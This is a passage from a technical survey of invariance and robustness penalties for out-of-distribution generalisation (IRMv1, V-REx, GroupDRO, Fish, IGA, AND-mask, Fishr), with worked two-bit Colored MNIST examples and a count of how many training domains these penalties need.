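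In practice gₑ is estimated from a batch, and the square of a noisy estimate is too high on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by splitting each domain's batch in half, computing the derivative on each half and multiplying the two. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), a paper on finding robust directions inside language models, still uses this estimate for its IRM baseline. Partway through training, it also raises λ from 1 to its full value and restarts the optimiser.

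On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for the network trained on greyscale images. Its training accuracy was 70.8%, far below ERM's 87.4%, as expected of a model that makes little use of colour. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues used test-domain accuracy to choose the settings for IRMv1 but not for ERM. The experiment therefore shows that good settings exist, but not that anyone could find them without test-domain labels.

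Arjovsky and colleagues also left open the theoretical question of whether a non-invariant predictor could have both a low loss and a low penalty. Kamath and colleagues found that it could, using a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### The two-bit model when IRM works

The model replaces each Colored MNIST image with two bits, as in the example in the first section. The label Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The shape bit X₁ differs from Y with probability α, the label noise, which is the same in every domain. The colour bit X₂ differs from Y with probability β, the colour noise, which varies between domains. The loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label.

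Let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, which are the correlations of shape and colour with the label. All the predictors that matter here have the form f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and the loss of such a predictor is

R = ½ (1 + w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ − 2a·w₁ − 2b·w₂)

In the case that matches Colored MNIST, label noise is 0.25 in every domain, and colour noise is 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training domains and 0.9 in the test domain. So a is 0.5, and b is 0.8 and 0.6 in training and −0.8 in the test domain.

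ERM learns w₁ = 0.29 and w₂ = 0.60, so it gives colour more weight than shape. Its average training loss is 0.218, compared with the test loss of 0.985 given earlier.

Under IRM's full constraint, a representation amounts to a grouping of the four possible inputs, and each group must have the same average label in both training domains. Kamath and colleagues check all 15 possible groups. Grouping by shape satisfies the constraint, because the average label is then 0.5 for one shape and −0.5 for the other in every domain. The only other groupings that satisfy it put all inputs together or separate them by whether shape and colour match, and both give every group an average label of zero. The constraint therefore allows only two predictors, f = 0.5·X₁ and the zero predictor. Their losses are 0.375 and 0.5 in every domain, so IRM selects the predictor based on shape.

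The scalar constraint behind IRMv1 requires gₑ = E[(f − Y)·f] to be zero in each training domain:

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ − a·w₁ − b·w₂ = 0

Only b differs between the domains. Subtracting one domain's equation from the other's leaves

w₂ · (2a·w₁ − 1) = 0

If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is either 0 or a, which gives the same two predictors as the full constraint. If w₂ is not zero, then w₁ = 1/(2a), and putting this back into the equation gives

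w₂² = ½ − 1/(4a²)

With a = 0.5, the right-hand side is −0.5, so no such solution exists. The scalar and full constraints lead to the same predictor, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows.

### The two-bit model when IRMv1 fails

The extra solutions appear when a² exceeds ½, which corresponds to label noise below about 0.146. Kamath and colleagues set label noise to 0.1, and colour noise to 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training domains and 0.9 in the test domain. Shape is now the stronger signal in both training domains, but because a = 0.8, the scalar constraint also permits a predictor that uses colour, with w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = 0.331. This predictor has a lower average training loss than the shape predictor, so the scalar version of IRM selects it.

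| Label noise | Predictor | w₁ (shape) | w₂ (colour) | Average training loss | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | ERM | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| 0.25 | IRM, full or scalar | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | IRM, full | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | IRM, scalar | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.159 | 0.38 |
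| 0.1 | Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM in the failure case, but the ERM predictor they list gives 0.30. With either figure, the scalar version does worse than ERM, even though it is designed to avoid relying on colour. Increasing λ raises the test loss, because the solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the scalar one and the weight on colour rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

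The failure affects the predictors' confidence but not the class they predict. All three non-zero predictors for label noise 0.1 weight shape more than colour, so they follow shape on every input and are right 90% of the time in every domain. Measuring only accuracy would therefore show no difference between them. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) makes this point about Colored MNIST in general and recommends reporting the loss as well.

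The same kind of failure occurs with logistic loss, so squared error is not the cause. Kamath and colleagues found it at label noise 0.05, and the extra solutions exist for any label noise below about 0.077.

### What the scalar constraint misses

The full constraint requires the right prediction for each feature value, while the scalar constraint requires only that the errors cancel when averaged over all of them. In the failure case, suppose the shape bit is +1. The predictor gives one value when colour agrees with shape and another when it doesn't. Using the two-bit model's probabilities, one can compare these with the true average labels:

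| Colour bit | Prediction | Average label, colour noise 0.2 | Average label, colour noise 0.25 | Average label, test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with shape | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| Disagrees with shape | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

The prediction is too high when the bits agree and too low when they disagree. gₑ weights each error by how often the case occurs and how large the prediction is. The two weighted errors cancel exactly, even in the test domain, where the predictions are badly wrong.

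For this reason, more training domains of the same kind don't help. When w₁ = 1/(2a), the terms with b drop out of the constraint, so the predictor satisfies it at every level of colour noise. Scalar IRM still selects this predictor unless the average colour noise in training exceeds roughly 0.29.

Huh and Baidya explain the gap in a similar way. With squared error, the full constraint requires the average label given an output o to equal o, so this average must be the same in every domain. The scalar version requires only E[o·Y] = E[o²], and E[o²] can vary between domains, so the domains need not agree. They show that the problem remains with any limited set of test functions in place of the single scalar. Kamath and colleagues prove that letting φ produce several features and combining them with a linear classifier permits exactly the same predictors as the scalar, so this doesn't help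 either.

With two training domains, IRMv1 also imposes only two conditions on a network that may have millions of weights. Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, likewise warn that the penalty can be arbitrarily small for representations that are not invariant. Kamath and colleagues summarise an example by Rosenfeld and colleagues in which a predictor comes close to the optimum of IRMv1 but does no better than ERM far from the training domains.

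As an alternative, Huh and Baidya propose MRI-v1, which compares E[o·Y] directly between domains. In the two-bit model, this requires w₁a + w₂b to be the same in both training domains, and since b differs between them, w₂ must be zero. The equation is linear, so there are no extra solutions. However, the method assumes that the label frequencies and the distribution of the reliable features are the same in every domain. It is closely related to the class-conditional penalties and fails under the same changes.

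To test how much the failure matters for actual networks, Kamath and colleagues trained a small one on Colored MNIST images 100 times per method, with randomly chosen settings. With label noise 0.25, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they selected the run with the best training objective, its test loss was notably worse than that of always predicting zero. With label noise 0.1, IRMv1 and ERM performed about equally, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 does worse. This predicted disadvantage became more visible when they processed shape and colour in separate branches of the network, which is closer to the two-bit model. It was clearest in a version where colour was the reliable feature.

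Even the full constraint can lead to the wrong choice, so a better relaxation would not remove every difficulty. Kamath and colleagues constructed a family of domains in which each of two features gives an invariant predictor. The first predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. The second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09·θ, where θ varies by domain between −1/6 and 1/3. Its loss varies because its feature is informative less often in some domains than in others, although the average label given the feature is stable. If θ is negative in all the training domains, IRM selects the second predictor, whose loss in other domains can approach 0.5, no better than always predicting zero. The example is artificial and the differences in loss are small, but it shows that IRM can find every invariant predictor and still not minimise the worst-case loss, which was its original aim.

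### Finite samples

The calculations so far use exact probabilities. In a sample of real data, the label noise differs slightly from its true value, and even that difference violates a strict constraint.

Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this with label noise of 0.25 and three training domains with colour noise of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With these exact probabilities, IRM finds the shape predictor. They then change the label noise to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and the colour noise by similar amounts. A deviation of 0.005 is typical for a sample of 7,500 examples. The best weight for shape becomes 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three domains. No non-zero weight is exactly right in all three, and the only predictor that still satisfies the scalar constraint is zero.

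IRMv1 is less strict, because a finite λ allows small violations. In the formulas above, λ = 1,000 reduces the weight on colour to about 0.03 with the exact probabilities, so a penalty of this size works as intended. With the slightly altered probabilities, always predicting zero has a lower total than the shape predictor once λ exceeds about 7,400. Kamath and colleagues likewise found that the solution changes little with the added noise until λ is large, and then jumps to zero. Many of the values people try are beyond this point; for Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues sampled λ between 100 and 1,000,000.

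The threshold depends on the amount of data and on how much the domains differ, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ. They suggest instead allowing the classifier to be slightly worse than the best one in each domain, but how to train with such a constraint is still an open problem.

A moderate λ has a drawback too, because it leaves some of the shortcut in place. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse a simple model in which a feature's influence on the prediction is the product of two weights. Near the point where both weights are zero, the IRMv1 penalty has no quadratic term in the weights, only terms of fourth order and higher. Their analysis implies that such a penalty shrinks a shortcut gradually as λ grows but never removes it completely. Penalties with a quadratic term, which include some forms of CORAL and MMD, can remove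 it at a finite λ.

### The optimiser and collapse to a constant

Even when the right predictor satisfies the constraint, training may not find it. In a problem with two weights, the equation gₑ = 0 describes an ellipse for each domain, and the solutions are the separate points where the ellipses cross. The zero predictor is always one of these points. Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent from several starting points on a small regression problem of this kind, with a penalty weight of 50,000. Most runs failed to reach the invariant solution.

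The usual way of training makes this harder. A squared penalty is flat where gₑ = 0, so near the constraint it exerts almost no force, and the prediction loss pulls the solution slightly away. Reducing the gap requires an ever larger λ, which makes training slow and unstable. Huh and Baidya compared this penalty method with the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique from the 1970s that adds another term for each domain:

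Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ·gₑ² + νₑ·gₑ ]

Each multiplier νₑ usually starts at zero and accumulates the remaining values of gₑ during training. If gₑ stays positive, νₑ keeps growing until the new term balances the pull of the prediction loss. The constraint can then hold almost exactly with λ at about 10.

They trained both versions on the original Colored MNIST and on their own dataset, Shape-Texture, whose images overlay coarse and fine wave patterns. The direction of the coarse waves is a reliable sign of the label, while that of the fine waves is spurious. The penalty method used a weight of 10,000. The last row for each dataset shows ERM trained on data without the spurious correlation, as an indication of what is achievable.

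| Dataset | Training method | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | ERM | 0.36 | 1.44 | 10% |
| Colored MNIST | IRMv1, penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 | 23% |
| Colored MNIST | IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.62 | 0.69 | 66% |
| Colored MNIST | ERM, no spurious correlation | 0.57 | 0.58 | 74% |
| Shape-Texture | ERM | 0.24 | 1.16 | 50% |
| Shape-Texture | IRMv1, penalty | 0.69 | 0.69 | 52% |
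| Shape-Texture | IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.40 | 0.51 | 77% |
| Shape-Texture | ERM, no spurious correlation | 0.47 | 0.47 | 86% |

A loss of 0.69 is ln 2, the cross-entropy of a model that outputs zero for every image and so assigns each class a probability of 50%. Multiplying zero by any number gives zero, so gₑ is zero in every domain. The penalty therefore vanishes, and the model counts as perfectly invariant even though it has learned nothing useful.

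A test loss of 0.69 is a sign of collapse only if the training loss has the same value. On Colored MNIST, the augmented Lagrangian version also has a test loss of 0.69, but its training loss is 0.62 and it is right 66% of the time, so it has not collapsed. Oddly, the collapsed network was right in 73% of training cases and 23% of test cases on the same dataset, with large variation between runs. Presumably its outputs were very close to zero, but their signs, which determine the predicted class, still followed colour.

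The penalty method does not always collapse. Arjovsky and colleagues used it to reach 66.9% on the same task. They used a different network, trained it for about 500 steps rather than Huh and Baidya's 10,000, and selected the settings with the help of the test domain. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the result, reports more than 60% test accuracy after trying many settings and tricks. Training could be quite unstable depending on the random seed. It most often failed because the penalty weight was so large that the network gave the same output for every image and never recovered.

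A better optimiser can only find solutions that the scalar constraint permits. On a version of Colored MNIST with less label noise, the augmented Lagrangian reduced the test loss of IRMv1 from 0.69 to 0.47 and raised its accuracy to 91%. But the training loss was 0.17, and the gap suggests that the network still relied on colour, as in the failure case of the two-bit model. MRI-v1, trained in the same way, had a test loss of 0.29 and a similar accuracy. On two-class tasks from two collections of real photographs, IRMv1 with the augmented Lagrangian was no more accurate than ERM. Huh and Baidya attribute this to the domains having too little in common, which also limits their own method.

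IRMv1 has done better in more recent experiments with text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on features from a frozen pretrained language model, DistilBERT. They built shortcuts into three text datasets by inserting words that depend on the label, through a hidden common cause, and by selecting which examples to keep. The shortcuts differed in strength between the two training domains and reversed direction in the test domain. In all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, IRMv1 was more accurate than ERM on the test domain, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but less accurate on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. A complete reversal is the kind of shift that favours IRM most. For the inserted words, they also flipped 20% of the labels, which is well above the level of label noise at which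 the scalar constraint starts to admit the wrong predictor in the two-bit model with logistic loss.

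## Penalties that equalise losses or gradients across domains

The IRMv1 penalty tests, separately in each domain, whether rescaling the model's outputs would reduce the loss. A simpler test is to compare the losses across domains. A model that relies on a spurious attribute has a lower loss in domains where that attribute predicts the label better, so unequal losses can be a sign of this reliance. Other methods similarly compare the gradients of the losses, which show how changing the model's weights would reduce the loss in each domain.

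### V-REx: the variance of the losses

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, which minimises

(1/K) Σₑ Rₑ + λ · (1/K) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄)²

where R̄ is the average of the K domain losses. The penalty is therefore their variance.

Suppose the losses in three domains are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. Their average is 0.4 and their variance is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.047. Another predictor has a loss of 0.45 in every domain. Its average is higher but its variance is zero, so it has the lower V-REx objective once λ exceeds about 1.1.

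During training, the penalty reweights the domains, multiplying the gradient of domain e's loss by a weight proportional to 1 + 2λ(Rₑ − R̄). With λ = 1, the weights in the example are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6. With λ = 10, they are −3, −1 and 7, so training pushes the loss up in the two easier domains.

Negative weights make sense if the test domain lies outside the range of the training domains. On Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first training domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the test domain. Since 10% = 8 × 80% − 7 × 90%, any predictor's test loss is 8 times its loss in the second training domain minus 7 times its loss in the first. In the two-bit model, ERM has training losses of 0.167 and 0.269, which extrapolate to its test loss of 0.985. If a predictor's two training losses are equal, its test loss is the same.

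V-REx also avoids the failure of IRMv1 in that model. The losses are equal in both domains only if w₂(1 − a·w₁) = 0, so either the predictor ignores colour or w₁ = 1/a. With label noise of 0.1, the best predictor with w₁ = 1/a has a loss of 0.28, compared with 0.18 for the shape predictor, and the shape predictor also has the lower loss at every other level of label noise. The predictor that IRMv1 wrongly selects has losses of 0.151 and 0.167, so V-REx penalises it, but the difference is so small that λ must exceed about 300 before the shape predictor has the lower total.

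V-REx also differs from IRM when only the distribution of inputs shifts. If P(Y | X) is the same in every domain, a predictor that uses the whole input already satisfies IRM's constraint. A model of limited capacity may still fit common inputs at the expense of rare ones, and V-REx counteracts this if the rare inputs are more frequent in one of the domains. Krueger and colleagues tested both kinds of shift together by making the classes, digits or shades of colour in Colored MNIST unequally frequent across domains. At strong imbalances, they tried 340 random settings for each method. IRM never beat chance, while V-REx did so in 4.4% of trials with imbalanced classes, 23.7% with imbalanced digits and 2.0% with imbalanced shades. Most V-REx settings also failed, so the method has an advantage only if good settings can be found.

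Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) considered V-REx practical but thought it lacked theoretical support. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, they proposed a slightly different variance penalty and a theory-based scheme for choosing its weight.

### When some domains are harder than others

A high loss in one domain can mean that a shortcut fails there or that the labels there are harder to predict, and the variance penalty treats both cases alike. Krueger and colleagues prove that equalising losses across domains leads to the causal predictor under certain conditions, including that the label is equally predictable for every input.

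Suppose that in every hospital, the best prediction is right 95% of the time for a clear scan and 60% of the time for a blurred one. In hospital A, 90% of scans are clear, and in hospital B, 50% are. A model that gives the correct probabilities satisfies predictor invariance, but its cross-entropy loss is 0.25 in A and 0.44 in B. If the features do not reveal the hospital, the two losses can be equal only if clear and blurred scans have the same loss. No model can have a loss below 0.67 on blurred scans, so a strict V-REx penalty raises the loss on clear scans to 0.67 without improving predictions for blurred scans. It can do this, for example, by lowering the model's confidence in its predictions for clear scans from 95% to about 51%.

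V-REx can even select the wrong feature. In the regression problem that introduced IRM, X₁ is a cause of the label, X₂ is an effect of it, and the noise variance σ² of X₁ and Y is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The prediction αX₁ + βX₂ has a mean squared error of

σ²(α + β − 1)² + σ²(β − 1)² + β²

This is the same in both domains only if β = 1 and α = 0, so V-REx uses only the effect, X₂. This result doesn't depend on how accurate X₂ is. If the noise in X₂ had a variance of 100 instead of 1, a strict penalty would still choose X₂ over the causal predictor, even though X₂ would have an error of 100 in both domains and the causal predictor has errors of 10 and 20.

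Krueger and colleagues derive this failure for the case where only the label noise varies. In one of their simulations with varying label noise, the average squared error in the weights on non-causal inputs was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. They tried to correct for noise by subtracting the label's variance from each domain's loss, but this did not solve the problem and made V-REx worse where the noise was equal.

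IRM works in these simulations because it compares average labels, which do not depend on the amount of noise around them. With two-valued labels, noise can change the average. If one hospital records more wrong diagnoses than another, the proportion of patients labelled ill for a given feature value also differs between them, and predictor invariance itself fails.

### GroupDRO: the loss of the worst group

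GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, also responds to unequal losses but does not try to equalise them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the largest loss among a set of groups:

min over f of max over g of R_g(f)

Minimising the largest group loss, as GroupDRO does, also protects against any mixture of the groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses and cannot exceed the largest one. GroupDRO is a robustness objective rather than an invariance penalty, since it does not require anything to stay the same across groups. In the scan example, the correct probabilities give hospital B its lowest possible loss, and hospital A's loss is lower than that. Making the predictions for clear scans worse would therefore not reduce the GroupDRO objective.

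But GroupDRO cannot extrapolate, because it never gives a group negative weight. With the two Colored MNIST training domains as groups, it selects the best predictor for the domain where colour is less reliable. In the two-bit model, this predictor has weights of 0.35 on shape and 0.49 on colour. Its test loss of 0.83 is better than ERM's but worse than that of always predicting zero. On the actual images, Krueger and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 22.3% for GroupDRO.

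Sagawa and colleagues instead form a group for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, but these images form their own group, so a model that relies on the background has a high worst-group loss. Forming these groups requires knowing the spurious attribute and labelling it in every training image.

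With standard settings, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the loss was near zero in every group and GroupDRO had little left to improve. On a dataset of celebrity faces, its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1%, the same as ERM's. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights, which prevented the perfect fit, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%, while ERM's fell to 37.8%.

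Memorisation affects V-REx in the same way. Krueger and colleagues found that long training with ERM alone made the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties very small on Colored MNIST. They got the best results by increasing λ at about the time overfitting began. Increasing it earlier pushed the model towards a constant output.

Focusing on the worst group can also cause problems when that group is small. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) describes a toy problem with domains of 490, 490 and 20 examples. GroupDRO avoided the spurious feature but gave extra weight to the smallest domain, whose few examples provided a noisy signal. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* turns the focus on the worst group into a penalty for use on language-model activations. The penalty is the largest domain loss minus the average, so losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 would give a penalty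 of 0.3.

### Fish, IGA and AND-mask: agreement between gradients

A domain's gradient gₑ lists the derivatives of its loss with respect to the model's weights, and a small step in the opposite direction reduces that loss. If the gradients of two domains point the same way, a single step reduces both losses. Gradient methods are based on the idea that this agreement is evidence that the model is learning something valid in both domains.

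*Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* (2021) compared the gradients of individual images of the same class and found that they were more similar within a domain than across domains. This fits the idea that conflicting gradients reflect domain-specific information. But images from the same domain also look more alike, so the conflicts need not come from spurious attributes.

Fish rewards a large inner product between gradients. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, start from the objective

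(1/K) Σₑ Rₑ − λ · (average of gᵢ·gⱼ over all pairs of domains)

Minimising this directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive for large networks. Fish approximates it as follows:

1. Copy the model.
2. Update the copy with one ordinary gradient step on a batch from each domain in turn, in random order.
3. Move the original model part of the way towards the copy.

The order of the steps matters because the second gradient is evaluated after the first step. With step size α and second-derivative matrix H₂, the second gradient is approximately g₂ − αH₂g₁. Averaged over both orders, the copy moves by approximately −α(g₁ + g₂) plus (α²/2) times the gradient of g₁·g₂. The first term is ordinary training, and the second increases the inner product.

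Shi and colleagues tested whether the domain labels matter to Fish, using images of squares and ovals in which every training domain had its own two colours, one for each shape. With ten domains, Fish reached 100% test accuracy. When they grouped the data at random instead of by domain, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. On VLCS, a collection of real photographs, random grouping made no clear difference.

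IGA, or inter-environment gradient alignment, penalises the variance of the gradients between domains. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, use

Ω_IGA = (1/K) Σₑ ‖gₑ − ḡ‖²

where ḡ is the average gradient. They evaluate the prediction loss after one further gradient step, which turns out to be important. In the two-bit model with label noise of 0.25, the penalty is zero only for weights of 2 on shape and 0 on colour. This predictor ignores colour but is far too confident. A gradient step of size 1 then reduces the weight on shape to 0.5, which is the correct value.

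The penalty needs accurate gradients, because random variation within small batches looks like variation between domains. Koyama and Yamaguchi used all the training data at every step and could not train a good predictor with smaller batches. Shi and colleagues add that if one predictor minimises the loss in every training domain, its gradients are all zero, so IGA gives the same result as ERM even if that predictor relies on a shortcut.

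AND-mask changes the update instead of adding a penalty. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020) compares ordinary training to learning from two books of chess puzzles, one with arrows printed on the boards and the other with handwritten solutions. A reader can solve both books by following the arrows in one and the notes in the other, but only learning chess helps with a third book. Averaging gradients across domains keeps both shortcuts. AND-mask therefore updates a weight only if enough domains agree on the sign of its gradient. With ten domains and a threshold τ of 0.6, at least eight must agree.

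AND-mask ignores the size of the gradients. With few domains, signs also often agree by chance. If the gradients from three domains are random, their signs all match a quarter of the time. The result also depends on how the inputs are represented. In a test by Koyama and Yamaguchi with five training domains, AND-mask had an error rate of 0 when each input was a separate feature, but 46% after they mixed the features with a matrix. IGA had an error rate of 0 in both versions.

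### Fishr: the spread of gradients within each domain

Fish, IGA and AND-mask all use one average gradient per domain. *Fishr* compares how much the gradients of individual examples vary. If vₑ lists the variance of each weight's gradient within domain e, the penalty is

Ω_Fishr = (1/K) Σₑ ‖vₑ − v̄‖²

where v̄ is the average of the vₑ. Suppose the gradients for one weight are −1 and 1 for two examples in one domain, and −3 and 3 in another. Both averages are zero, so IGA finds no difference, but the sample variances are 2 and 18 and the Fishr penalty is 64.

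The method aims to match the shape of the loss around the trained model across domains. Near a solution, the variance of the gradients is closely related to the curvature of the loss. If the curvature differs between domains, a small change to the weights may be harmful in one domain but not in another. On Colored MNIST, the variances were almost exactly proportional to the curvatures for each weight. Computing the variances for the whole network takes too much memory in larger models, so the method then uses only the final classifier, which added 2.7% to training time on PACS.

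Fishr also equalises losses. For a two-class model, the gradient with respect to the classifier's constant term is the prediction minus the label, so its variance is the mean squared error when its average is zero. This part of the penalty is then V-REx with squared error. The other parts compare squared errors weighted by the square of each feature. *Fishr* presents the link as an advantage, and on Colored MNIST the squared difference between the domain losses was 0.01 under ERM and 0.000004 under Fishr.

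But the objection about unequal noise then applies to Fishr too. In the scan example, the correct probabilities have a mean squared error of 0.067 in hospital A and 0.144 in hospital B, so Fishr penalises them.

### Shortcuts that are similar in every training domain

According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, matching gradients should encourage a causally invariant model. Whether it does depends on how much the shortcut's link to the label varies between domains. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) gives a favourable example, in which the shortcut is linked to the label in opposite directions in two domains. The table compares this example with the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, whose gradients list shape first and colour second.

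| Case | Gradients in the two domains | Inner product (Fish) | Variance (IGA) | Weights AND-mask updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious link reverses | (−1, −2) and (−1, 2) | −3 | 4 | Invariant feature only |
| Colored MNIST, start of training | (−0.5, −0.8) and (−0.5, −0.6) | 0.73 | 0.01 | Shape and colour |
| Colored MNIST, shape predictor | (0, −0.6) and (0, −0.45) | 0.27 | 0.006 | Colour |
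| Equal colour noise of 0.15, start of training | (−0.5, −0.7) in both | 0.74 | 0 | Shape and colour |

When the link between a spurious feature and the label reverses across training domains, the gradients for that feature have opposite signs, and AND-mask blocks the update. On Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label in the same direction in both training domains, so the gradient signs agree and AND-mask does not block the update. The signs agree even for a model that already uses only shape, because adding colour would reduce the loss in both domains.

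V-REx and IGA can still detect that colour is more useful in one domain than in the other, but in the two-bit model both penalties are proportional to the square of the difference in colour noise. If the noise were 0.10 and 0.11 instead of 0.10 and 0.20, the penalties would be 100 times smaller, so λ would have to be 100 times larger to compensate. A difference of 0.01 is also only about twice the typical sampling error with 7,500 examples. If the noise is equal, both penalties are zero for every predictor, so the best predictor under either method uses colour just as ERM does.

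## How many training domains the penalties need

With more training domains, a shortcut is less likely to work equally well in all of them. But real inputs contain many features that vary between domains, and some combination of these features may look stable even when no single feature does. The number of domains needed to rule out every such combination therefore depends on how many of these features there are.

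### A model with many environmental features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM in a model with two groups of features. An example in domain e arises in three steps:

1. The label y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise.
2. The label determines the averages of the features. The d_c invariant features z_c have average y·μ_c and variance σ_c². The d_e environmental features z_e have average y·μₑ and variance σₑ². All of them vary independently around their averages, following Gaussian distributions.
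3. A function f combines both groups into the input x. It never maps different features to the same input, so a suitable φ could recover them.

Only μₑ and σₑ² differ between domains. The learner has unlimited data from each training domain, so any failure comes from the objective, not sampling error. The target is the predictor that makes the best use of z_c and ignores z_e. If the environmental averages can take any value in a new domain, this predictor has the lowest worst-case loss.

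### The linear threshold

Suppose that f and φ are both linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM with its full constraint finds the invariant predictor if there are more than d_e training domains. With d_e or fewer domains, the constraint also permits a predictor that uses environmental features and has a lower training loss, so IRM selects it.

The reason is a count of equations and unknowns. Take a weighted sum p·z_e of the environmental features, with squared weights that add up to 1. Within each class the sum is Gaussian, with average y·(p·μₑ) and variance σₑ². Each unit of the sum then raises the log-odds of label +1 by 2(p·μₑ)/σₑ². A single classifier is right for this sum in every domain if the slope is the same everywhere:

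p·μₑ = c·σₑ² for every training domain e

The constant c only sets the scale. This gives one linear equation per domain, with the d_e weights as unknowns. When there are no more equations than unknowns, almost any set of domains has a solution. Each added domain removes one degree of freedom, until only the invariant features are left.

Suppose a scan has one invariant feature, with average 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and two environmental features, brightness and contrast. All variances are 1, and half the patients are ill. For ill patients, average brightness and contrast are 3 and 1 in hospital A, but 1 and 3 in hospital B. For healthy patients, these averages have the opposite signs. Neither brightness nor contrast has the same link to illness in both hospitals, but their sum averages 4 for ill patients in both. A classifier that uses the sum therefore satisfies IRM's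 constraint exactly. The best linear predictor for the pooled data also gives brightness and contrast equal weight, so IRM and ERM learn the same predictor. The last column of the table is for a hospital where average brightness and contrast for ill patients are −3 and −1.

| Features used | Accuracy in A and B | Accuracy where the link reverses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant feature only | 84% | 84% |
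| Brightness and contrast only | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| All three (ERM and IRM) | 99.9% | 1% |

In a third training hospital with averages of 2 and 1, the sum would be 3 rather than 4. No other weighted sum works in all three hospitals, so IRM would use the invariant feature instead. But a third hospital with averages of 2 and 2 wouldn't rule out the sum, which would again be 4. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that no domain's averages are a weighted average of the other domains' averages.

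The count needs a small correction when the variances differ between domains, because the proof then relies on a further condition that no set of exactly d_e + 1 domains can meet. Suppose there is one environmental feature, with average 1 and variance 1 in one domain and average 2 and variance 3 in another. Adding it to 2.41 times the invariant feature from the example gives a sum that has the same best classifier in both domains and predicts the label better than the invariant feature alone. IRM would therefore still produce a non-invariant predictor, even though there are more domains than environmental features. One more domain normally removes this solution too.

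Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that IRM works with enough domains, but the number they require depends on the size of the input. For d inputs and a representation of rank r, it must exceed d − r + d/r, which for images would run into the thousands. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a lower threshold and show that fewer domains are not enough. Nobody knows the number of environmental features, d_e, in real photographs, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect it to be far larger than the number of domains. PACS has three training domains, enough for at most two environmental features. The two-bit model of Colored MNIST has only one environmental feature, so failures there come from the scalar form of the constraint, not a shortage of domains.

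They also checked the threshold on data simulated from their model, with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features gave 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental ones gave 99.8% until their link to the label was reversed at test time. With up to six training domains, IRM failed under this reversal much as ERM did, though it occasionally succeeded with exactly six. With more than six, it came close to the invariant predictor. IRM training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they carefully tuned λ and the learning rate.

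### Lower loss without any invariant feature

A predictor that used environmental features only slightly might do little harm, but in the hospital example brightness and contrast alone give a lower training error than the invariant feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this can happen whenever there are at most d_e domains. The environmental predictor has the lower error in every domain where its signal, (p·μₑ)/σₑ, is stronger than the invariant signal, ‖μ_c‖/σ_c, provided the classes are not too unbalanced.

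In their simulations, with averages drawn at random and variances of 1, the environmental signal was close to √(d_e − K) for K training domains. They took √d_c as a typical invariant signal, which suggests that the environmental predictor still does better until K reaches about d_e − d_c. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, that would be about 90 domains.

V-REx does no better in the example, because the predictor that uses only brightness and contrast has the same loss in both hospitals and therefore a V-REx penalty of zero at any λ. If the variances differ between domains, a different choice of weights makes the error rates equal.

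### Non-linear representations

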